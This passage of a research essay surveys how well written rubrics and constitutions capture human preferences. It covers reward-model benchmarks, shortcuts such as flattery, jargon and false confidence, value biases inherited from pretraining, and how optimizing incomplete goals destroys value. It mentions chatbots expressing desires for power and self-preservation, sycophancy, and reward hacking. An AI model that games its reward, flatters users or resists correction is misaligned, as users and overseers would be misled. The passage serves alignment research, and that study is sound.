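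With the rubric in its prompt, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. A reward model that the company Skywork built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data.

That factor overstates what the 70 comparisons contributed, because Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% without any rubric. The rubric added 6.5 points, and the model also took a majority vote over ten attempts at each judgement. Among the trained reward models compared, the best scored 86.5%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, an existing hand-written prompt that used none of the 70 comparisons scored 83.2%, slightly above the rubric's 82.3%. Criteria extracted from GPT-4's preferences worked almost as well as criteria extracted from people's. These results suggest that the rubric mainly selects among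 standards the model already has.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on judging images, argues for this interpretation. It holds that models have already learned what people prefer and lack only a stable, structured way to apply that knowledge. Adding a rubric raised agreement with human judgements by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. The smallest of the three models gained more than the strongest on every test, which would be expected if the strongest already applied most of the criteria without a rubric.

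### General principles and criteria for a single question

General criteria can also predict people's preferences no better than chance. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts compared each pair, and the majority decided which report counted as better. A general rubric written by people identified the better report in 48.8% of the test pairs.

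Criteria written for each particular question did better. Those written by GPT-5 reached 60.8% accuracy, slightly above the 59.9% GPT-5 reached when asked directly which report was better. The researchers then trained a model to write criteria for any question, rewarding it when its criteria favoured the report the experts had preferred. This raised accuracy to 65.7%.

The general rubric failed partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. They generated several reports for each question, removed those with evident errors or poor reasoning, and kept the best two. Both reports in a pair would therefore usually satisfy a principle such as "be accurate". That principle can help explain why people reject a bad report, but it can't be used to predict which of two good ones they will choose. So how far preferences can be compressed depends heavily on which options people are asked to compare.

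The better accuracy also required a longer description. A list of criteria for one question is short, but Bob can't derive it from the question unless he has the model that writes it. That model has 30 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it on about 4,500 of the pairs. The relevant criteria change from case to case, which particularists might welcome, but the model that produces them is still a finite rule.

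In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on only 3,000 examples. Their model reads both answers before it writes the criteria, so a criterion can be just a verdict on that pair. For instance, "the answer should not round the intermediate results" may be a general standard, or it may only identify the answer the model has already decided to reject. High accuracy with such criteria is weaker evidence that a short standard exists.

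Liu and colleagues also found that rubrics can be much longer than necessary. In an existing dataset, most comparisons came with at least seven criteria. When they deleted some at random and retrained the judging model, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points. The number of criteria in a rubric is therefore only an upper limit on how many are needed to account for the choices.

### Short for which reader?

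The opposite extreme from criteria for one question is a principle meant to cover everything. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested such a principle at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using models that are now long out of date. They wanted to discourage a chatbot from expressing five traits, including desires for power and self-preservation. One constitution contained four principles for each trait, while the other contained nine variations on "do what's best for humanity" and named none of the traits.

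On some traits, a preference model trained with the general constitution did nearly as well as one trained with the specific principles. The general model did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggested that this trait is less obviously connected to what is good for humanity. They concluded that a general principle can partly replace a long list, but a detailed constitution gives finer control over particular harms.

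The general constitution worked only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. With models of 52 billion or fewer, it was largely ineffective at picking out the traits. "Do what's best for humanity" takes 27 bytes whatever the model's size, but it is useful only to a model that can work out what it implies about, say, an AI that expresses a desire to copy itself. A weaker model also had trouble with the reversed AlpacaEval labels. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o's constitutions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, it did no better than guessing. Anthropic's Claude models followed the constitutions better, though with some loss.

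Xie and colleagues found the effect in five models, all since superseded. Each model judged the RewardBench 2 cases with and without the same text. Most cases have four candidate answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model that applies the criteria | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 82.3% |
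| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.7% | 86.9% |

The criteria never raise the score by more than seven points, while the choice of model changes it by more than 40. A written principle is thus a description conditional on its reader, so its length means little unless the reader is also specified. Nearly all the information in a phrase like "do what's best for humanity" comes from the reader. Kundu and colleagues consider this a significant drawback, because a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to a model that nobody can inspect.

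### Turning a published constitution into a score

The constitutions developers publish in 2026 are far more detailed than one sentence. Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI publishes a specification for its own models. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) write in *From Constitutions to Control* that only a few such documents cover a broad range of behaviour. Claude's constitution discusses harm and helpfulness at the greatest length, and also covers honesty, human oversight, moral judgement and how to balance conflicting instructions.

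Gaebler and colleagues tried to make this constitution precise enough to calculate a score from it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 break it down into separate items, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback. Each item has a definition, a scale and instructions for grading. After several rounds of revision they had 329 items. An answer's reward is then

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k,$$

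where $s_k$ is its score on item $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that item.

A constitution can ask for both helpfulness and caution, but it is hard to write down exactly how much weight each should get. The researchers therefore estimated the weights from rankings by three open models, which used the constitution to compare answers. They used only 89 of the rubric's 329 items, mainly because many of the others described behaviour that seldom or never came up in the experiments. At ten bits each, the 89 weights take 890 bits. The other 240 would take 2,400 bits, and the rankings contained little or no information about them. This is a practical case of Yudkowsky's worry about the missing 50 bytes, except that the rubric shows which weights are missing.

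The estimated weights also showed how differently models can apply the same text. Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Yet the weight on sycophancy was positive when Google's Gemma 3 did the ranking, close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Because sycophancy had its own item, the researchers could see the mistake and correct it. Models trained with a strong penalty on that item changed their ratings of a poem much less when the user claimed to like or dislike it.

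A short description can even improve on the data, because it cannot express some of the data's errors. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour stereotypical job recommendations for men and women, so an exact description of the labels would have had to include this bias. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them. The rubric passed on very little of it, because its item on discrimination records whether an answer treats people differently but not which group benefits.

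### Noise, disagreement and missing structure

Written principles can fail to predict a choice for three reasons. The person may have made a slip or chosen almost at random. The person may have a settled preference that other people don't share. Or the choice may follow a pattern that the principles leave out. Only the third reason means the principles are too short to describe what people have in common.

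One way to measure the structure that short descriptions miss is to compare them with a larger model that learns from the same choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, they trained a small network to describe the difference between two answers using 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model then put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request".

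Prediction was scored on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the full text of the answers scored 0.766. On average across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that only five to ten concepts account for much of what is predictable in six datasets.

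The missing third can't be noise, since the reward model predicted it. Most of it was probably lost before the compression into 32 features, because the network worked from embeddings of the answers instead of the text itself. The features achieved 84% of the improvement possible with those embeddings, which implies that the embeddings captured only about 80% of what the reward model did. Reducing them to 32 features lost roughly 13 more percentage points.

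The reward model's own errors are harder to divide up. In Lv and colleagues' data, two experts who compared the same pair of reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life, ranging from 0.50 for law to 0.35 for the arts on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

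Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, in which case their model, at 65.7%, would have closed most of the gap. But the limit depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose that the better report is obvious to everyone in 43% of pairs and that each expert in effect chooses at random in the other 57%. Two experts would then agree 71.4% of the time, and no model could predict the majority's choice more often than that. Now suppose instead that one report is better in every pair and that each expert has an 83% chance of recognising it. Two experts would again agree about 71.4% of the time, but a model that always identified the better report would match the majority of three in 92% of pairs. About 57% of verdicts would be unanimous in both cases, so the agreement figures can't show whether the model is six points from the limit or 26.

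Disagreement between people differs from noise because it becomes predictable once we know who is choosing. Suppose half of the people prefer the shorter answer 80% of the time and the other half prefer the longer answer 80% of the time. If we pool their choices, length appears not to matter. Recording which group each person belongs to takes one bit per person and lets us predict every choice with 80% accuracy. This saves 0.28 bits per comparison, so after four comparisons by the same person, the saving exceeds the added bit.

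Real datasets contain conflicts like this. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that refused their request. The labellers of HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, which the labellers of two other datasets disliked. Developers often combine such datasets for training, so the training data may contain contradictory signals.

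Groups within a single dataset differ too. Findeis and colleagues studied PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,396 people from many countries, and extracted separate constitutions for two groups born in different regions. One group's constitutions favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detailed ones. Each group's constitutions predicted its own choices better than the other group's did. But the researchers had only 30 comparisons for one group and 80 for the other, and they tested the constitutions on the comparisons they had extracted them from. Some of the difference may therefore be due to chance.

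Individual differences of this kind can take little space to describe. Movva and colleagues used a few choices per person to estimate personal weights for some of their features, which improved their predictions of that person's other choices. Weights for all 32 features, at ten bits each, would take 40 bytes per person, far less than the kilobyte assumed in the earlier estimate for eight billion people. However, these features describe how someone likes a chatbot to answer and leave out most of what that person values.

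A principle that predicts choices may also differ from the reason behind them. Findeis and colleagues found that "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with about 57% of the choices in both PRISM and a dataset from LMArena. Hardly anyone would defend this as a principle, and people may have chosen the longer answers because they contained more information. Different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, so agreement alone doesn't show which one people had in mind. Movva and colleagues checked their features against reasons that people had written down. In 60% of cases, the written reason matched at least one of the four features that applied to the pair of responses, compared with 33% for four features that did not apply.

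Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can reveal a preference only if the two answers people choose between differ in the relevant respect. For example, if every answer expresses secular values, the choices can't show whether people would prefer a religious one. In PRISM, the answers differ mostly in style, in tone and in whether they engage with a controversial question. In another dataset, Community Alignment, they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel, because its creators asked a model for answers with diverse values.

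## How well preference models judge cases unlike their training data

A model trained on comparisons between chatbot answers will later have to score answers unlike any its labellers saw. The Occam bound covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so researchers have to test whether the learned preferences carry over to other cases.

### Ways of testing

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it on pairs the model did not see in training and counts a tie as half correct, so a model that scores everything the same gets 50%.

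The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on where the unseen pairs come from, which is often the same source as the training pairs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that such a test only checks whether the model has learned the preferences in that source, with its particular questions, answer styles and labelling rules. The paper instead trains models on one source and tests them on others from which they have seen no examples.

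Researchers can also test a model on the preferences of people whose judgments it wasn't trained on. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that existing tests mainly measure correctness or usefulness for training, rather than whether a model captures what different users want. Another test uses pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better, for instance because it is longer or more neatly formatted. A model that judges by appearance will fail on these pairs even if it does well on ordinary ones.

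### Current scores

The most widely used general test is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 questions. Real users had asked chatbots about 70% of these questions, and no earlier test had included them. In five of the test's six parts, a model has to pick the one good answer out of four. One of these five adds an exact instruction to each question, such as to answer without the letter u. The sixth part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring, for example, red over green.

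Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on this test than on its predecessor. The best model in 2025 averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on exact instructions. Scores have hardly changed since. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* reported 85.0% for its own system, and Claude 4 Sonnet had already reached 86.9% when Xie and colleagues gave it their written criteria.

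Most of RewardBench 2 measures whether a model can recognise correct answers. Its questions about harmful requests are chosen to avoid areas where users might disagree about what a chatbot should do. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned values that people disagree about.

RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a model. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), each of its 1,327 items has one question, three good answers and three bad ones, with the answers varying in length and formatting. Pairing each good answer with each bad one gives nine comparisons per item, which are scored in easy, normal and hard groups, according to *RM-OPD* (2026). The good answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the bad answer is more elaborate in hard ones. A model that always picked the more elaborate answer would get 100%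 on the easy pairs and 0% on the hard ones.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for a range of reward models, including these:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

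The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much style affects each model's scores. For the model in the top row, the three accuracies correspond to score differences of 2.1, 0.9 and −0.3 points. On average, correctness adds about 0.9 points to an answer's score and a more elaborate style adds about 1.2, so style has the larger effect. For the model in the bottom row, correctness adds about 1.8 points and style about 0.8.

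The 0.6-billion-parameter model scores almost 13 points higher on the hard pairs than a model 45 times its size. The newer Skywork series was trained on 26 million comparisons and the older one on about 77,000. This suggests that data mattered more than size, although the newer series also started from newer language models. Another model in the newer series has the highest RM-Bench average in *Skill-RM*'s comparison, at 92.8%.

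Reward models score much lower when a test includes varied preferences. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 items about diverse preferences, each with four answers in controlled styles. The best model judged 70.0% of pairs correctly. When models had to choose among several answers, the highest accuracy was 49.3%.

| Test | What the model must do | Guessing | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
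| RewardBench 2 | Find the good answer among four | 25% | 86.9% |
| RM-Bench | Find the correct answer of two when styles differ | 50% | 92.8% |
| RMGAP | Match a stated or implied preference, two answers | 50% | 70.0% |

A preference model's score on general tests doesn't reliably predict how well it judges specialised work. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) notes that results depend heavily on the task and field, which is why researchers have built separate tests for areas such as web agents, images and law.

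### How much accuracy falls

Even small changes to the answers can reduce accuracy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model was right on 72.3% of pairs like those in its training data. When the experimenters replaced some words in the answers with random ones, its accuracy fell to 65.7%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance. The survey also reports that models that use a language model's own probabilities as the score lost up to seven points when the answers came from a different language model.

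Changing the subject of the training data can have little effect on a preference model's accuracy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained the same seven-billion-parameter language model separately on 800,000 pairs of posts from each of several online forums, using readers' votes as labels. They then tested how well each version predicted the choices of people comparing chatbots on LMArena. The version trained on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was right 62.8% of the time. A version trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board was right 62.9% of the time, although most users don't ask chatbots about mathematics.

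The source of the votes mattered more. Training on Quora gave 60.2% and training on Reddit only 55.1%, barely better than guessing. Reddit users may vote for different reasons, such as whether a reply is funny, so the lower score may reflect preferences that don't carry over from one group of people to another. But the forums also differ in the quality of their posts and votes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. ArmoRM, a published preference model built for judging chatbots, also scored 60.2% on the same test, so the low figures don't simply reflect a poor choice of training data.

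### Shortcuts as short rules

Models often fail on misleading pairs because they have learned shortcuts, cues that usually accompany a good answer but don't make it good. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five of them: length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add one cue while changing as little else as possible. For each cue, they asked three people to judge each of 100 of the resulting pairs, and took the majority's choice.

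Preference models favoured the version with the added cue more than 60% of the time, and they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. They did best on lists, because people liked lists too. Language models used as judges picked the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

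The training data may explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The rule "prefer the list" shortens the description of people's choices by an average of about 0.07 bits per such pair. If stating the rule takes 50 bits, the savings exceed that after about 700 pairs. The jargon rule saves so little per pair that it needs nearly 9,000, but a large dataset can contain that many.

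A shortcut also has to compete with better rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when a learner that minimises total description length should give it up. Suppose the longer rule takes $L_{\text{long}}$ bits to state and leaves $h_{\text{long}}$ bits per label to encode, and the shortcut takes $L_{\text{short}}$ and leaves $h_{\text{short}}$. The longer rule gives the shorter total once the number of examples exceeds

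$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{long}} - L_{\text{short}}}{h_{\text{short}} - h_{\text{long}}}.$$

The better a shortcut works on the training data, the more data a learner needs before it should switch to a more accurate rule. In an invented example, the list rule takes 40 bits and matches 90% of the labels, while a rule that tracks quality takes 1,040 bits and matches 95%. Each label then takes 0.47 bits under the list rule and 0.29 under the quality rule, so the learner should switch after about 5,500 pairs. If the list rule matched 94% of the labels, the learner would need about 24,000 pairs.

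Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether each digit was smaller or greater than five, and the digit's colour gave a simple but less reliable hint. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed numbers of examples at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

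More data did not always help, however. In another version, small watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate number of examples and switched to the watermarks when they had more. Preference data could contain similarly misleading cues, such as the habits of particular labellers, which a large model might learn to recognise. But the experiments used images with cleanly separated cues, and nobody has yet measured how much data would cause such a switch in models trained on human comparisons.

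He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, looked for shortcuts without a predefined list. They trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model had scored one answer above another, such as "breaks the solution into steps". To check a reason, they added the feature it named to the losing answer and removed it from the winning one. The reason passed if the losing answer's score rose and the winning answer's score fell. Fewer than half of the proposed reasons passed, even with the best version, so many plausible explanations of a reward model's scores are wrong.

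In one older reward model, the method found six likely shortcuts. Four were padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details and straying into related topics. The fifth was firmer language, such as "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect". The model also rewarded precise-sounding statements of uncertainty, such as adding that the figure holds with 80–90% confidence when nothing supports that range. All six can appear in a careful answer, but they are much easier to describe than care is.

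### More comparisons, or different ones

A preference model may fail on unfamiliar cases because it was trained on too few informative comparisons, because its inductive bias favours the wrong rule, or because the labels don't record what people value. To tell which cause is responsible, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

Wang and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on varying amounts of data, up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, and tested them on 12 other datasets. On pairs where one answer contained a planted error or was well written but off-topic, models of every size improved steadily with more data. On questions with a checkable answer, such as programming and mathematics problems, only the largest model improved consistently, and the smallest didn't improve at all.

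The training record also fits the idea that shortcuts are short rules. Very early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. With more training, it kept its accuracy on the first group and slowly improved on the second. The models' choices followed length more closely than people's did, but the gap shrank as data and model size grew. After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's errors on the training data dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues think it had found a more general way to represent preferences, although the drop happened in a single training run.

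For misleading pairs and checkable questions, these results support the first explanation, that the models needed more evidence and larger models made better use of it. Ordinary pairs provide that evidence slowly, though, because most of them fit the shortcut as well as the better rule. In the invented example, suppose a developer adds 500 pairs in which only the worse answer has a list to 1,000 ordinary pairs. The list rule then matches only 60% of the labels, and the quality rule gives the shorter total, at 1,470 bits against 1,496. The learner should switch to the quality rule after 1,500 pairs instead of 5,500.

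He and colleagues compared the two kinds of data directly. They took pairs of answers that people had judged, rewrote the rejected answer in each to include one of the shortcuts, and further trained three reward models on the rewritten pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Both test sets in the table contain answers designed to mislead.

| Reward model | Test | No extra pairs | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
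|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

For the two older models, ordinary pairs produced most of the improvement on RewardHackBench but at most a third of the improvement on JudgeBiasBench. The newer Skywork model gained about a point from either kind of data, perhaps because its much larger training set had already removed some of the same shortcuts.

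Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar remedy with mixed results. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and the average over all five cues fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already picked flattering answers less often than people did, and the new pairs made them pick those answers even less often. The models' scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer using only that test would not have noticed the shortcuts or the repair.

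### The same comparisons, different starting points

Training different language models on identical comparisons gives the clearest evidence about inductive bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to different words, "Freedom" and "Love".

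Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two families, using the same data and settings. During training on 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for the first third and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the gap. But models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of published reward models trained in a different way still differed after more than 630,000.

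The labels were the same, so they can't explain these differences. More likely, ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers contain very little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom, so the starting model's own tendencies determine which one the reward model prefers. In terms of conditional complexity, "love comes first" takes slightly fewer bits to describe given Gemma, and "freedom comes first" takes slightly fewer given Llama. Benchmarks can miss such differences, since these reward models performed similarly on RewardBench.

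The starting model also affects accuracy. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained two language models of about the same size to judge answers, each on 5,000 comparisons from the same dataset, and tested both on four other benchmarks. Tulu3-8B's average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 55.0%. Qwen3-8B's went from 75.0% to 74.7%, so nearly all its ability to judge these cases came from earlier training.

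Kawabata and Sugawara also found signs that the models weren't making full use of what they knew. On 300 of RM-Bench's hard pairs, the trained Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.7% with a good checklist Qwen3-8B had written itself, and fell to 49.3% with a bad one. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers sorted the checklists, using GPT-5 ratings based partly on how well each checklist separated the right answer from the wrong one. Still, the model could apply a suitable standard when it had one, but often failed to settle on it unaided.

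Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found something similar with small, older models on held-out pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The best model chose the preferred answer in 72% of pairs when it had only the text. Its accuracy rose to 83% when they also gave it four numbers for each answer: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request and how closely it matched the question.

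A model could in principle work out all four numbers from the text, so the text already contained at least some of the missing evidence. But the toxicity score helped most, and it came from a separate classifier that had learned about abusive language from other data. Because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, the four numbers may describe what these particular labellers liked, and nobody knows whether the gain would hold on another dataset.

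### What the labels record

Wang and colleagues tested their models on general preferences between chatbot answers, using votes from LMArena, ratings by trained experts and choices made by GPT-4. On all three, the models soon stopped improving with more data, and on some they got worse.

Wang and colleagues suspected that their models and some of the labels differed over style. As training went on, the models became less favourable to long answers, while many voters and GPT-4 continued to prefer them. Correcting for length and formatting changed the results considerably for the LMArena votes and GPT-4's choices, but hardly at all for the experts' ratings. After this correction, the largest model did better than the seven-billion-parameter one on the two human datasets. This suggests that some of the apparent failures occurred because the labels favoured long answers.

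Even after the correction, additional training data did not help, including on the experts' ratings. Perhaps Stack Exchange readers' votes contain only limited information about what chatbot users want, and the models had already learned it. If so, the comparisons still needed would have to come from chatbot users.

Adding more comparisons seems to improve preference models slowly. When Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model directly on 7,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, it predicted 64.8% of LMArena votes. When they trained it on a different set of 800,000 comparisons, it predicted 68.1%. Accuracy rose by about three points with over a hundred times as much data, though the two datasets also differed in other ways. Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement among the voters.

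A label can also correctly record which of two answers a person prefers without recording that both are unacceptable. In one pair from HH-RLHF, the user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. One answer suggests picking someone gullible and tricking them into handing over their wallet or phone. The other suggests filling the victim's locker with dog faeces. The labeller chose the first, though most people would object to both. A preference model that fits this pair learns to score theft by deception above humiliation, and may apply that ranking to cases where a harmless third option is available. More comparisons like this, or a better inductive bias, would not supply the missing judgement. The developer would have to ask labellers a different question, such as whether either answer is acceptable.

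### Moral judgement

Few of these tests include direct questions about right and wrong. The best-known attempt to learn such judgements from examples is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by people in the United States. People who checked the first version, released in 2021, accepted 92.1% of its answers to held-out questions.

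Delphi handled some of the changes of context that particularists emphasise. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is acceptable, and that exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is not. But members of the public soon found questions it got wrong. For example, it judged genocide acceptable if the question added that this would make everybody happy.

A shortcut would explain this error. In everyday situations, an act that makes everybody happy is almost always fine, so a rule that relies heavily on the phrase is short and very accurate. If this explanation is right, a few hundred well-chosen counterexamples should help more than another million ordinary judgements.

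Jiang and colleagues also report that Delphi had limited awareness of other cultures and reproduced social prejudices. More examples from the same people would not fix the limited cultural awareness. The prejudices may come from the labels, the underlying language model's training text, or both. Training the same model on other people's labels, and other models on the same labels, would help show which.

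In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared how people and several language models, all since superseded, responded to moral dilemmas. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question asked whether to refrain from an act instead of whether to perform it. The researchers also compared versions of a model with and without the training that turns it into a chatbot, and found that this training was the likely source of both tendencies.

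The rule "answer no" is very short, and it may work well on requests that a chatbot should refuse. Rewording a question is a useful test for unfamiliar moral cases because the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. If a model answers no when asked whether someone should pull a lever, and also when asked whether they should refrain from pulling it, at least one of its answers is wrong, whichever choice people think is right.

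## What a small error in learned values costs when a system optimises them

A preference model that gives an unusual answer the wrong score does little harm while it is only used to score answers that people already have. The error becomes dangerous when a developer trains another system to find whatever scores highest, because the search may lead directly to something the model scores too highly. According to the fragility thesis, even a slight error in the goal can then destroy most of the value, so an AI with 950 of Yudkowsky's 1,000 bytes might achieve none of it.

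### How the goods combine

Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources among health, friendship, knowledge and freedom. People value all four equally, but the system's learned goal omits freedom, so it gives 33.3 units to each of the other three and none to freedom.

If total value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, the best division gives each good 25 units and scores 4 × √25 = 20. The system's division scores 3 × √33.3 = 17.3, a loss of 13%. If total value is instead the geometric mean (the fourth root of the four amounts multiplied together), the best division scores 25 and the system's division scores zero.

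The learned goal lacks the same information in both cases, so the number of missing bits can't determine the loss. Including freedom, even with a very inaccurate weight, would also prevent much of the damage. If the learned goal is a weighted geometric mean that gives freedom a weight of 1% instead of 25%, the system spends one unit on freedom and 33 on each of the other goods. The true value is then 13.8, a loss of 45% instead of 100%.

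A comparison with the best possible outcome doesn't show whether people would be better off without the system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore uses two other reference values. One is the value people would have if nobody deployed the agent, and the other is the typically far lower value they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. Performance is catastrophic when the agent undoes the benefits of past human activity. If people start with 10 units of each good, the sum of square roots is 12.6, and even the system that ignores freedom improves on that. Under the geometric mean, the same system lowers the value from 10 to zero.

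### Goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when an incomplete goal is bound to be harmful. In their model, the state of the world has attributes, and people want more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a minimum below which it can't fall. A robot receives a goal that covers only some of the attributes and pursues that goal as far as it can.

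If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that its goal includes. A second theorem gives two conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than that level. The second condition holds, for example, when further increases in each attribute add less and less value relative to the resources they use.

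Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus quality ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, value rose at first but eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the goal included.

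The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the condition in the second theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum may protect people. In one of his examples, a world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, and a system that pursues only happiness ends with 4.25 and 0. The total rises from 4 to 4.25, although 6.64 was possible. If the world had started with 3 units of each, the same system would have made it worse. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though incomplete goals can do harm under those functions too.

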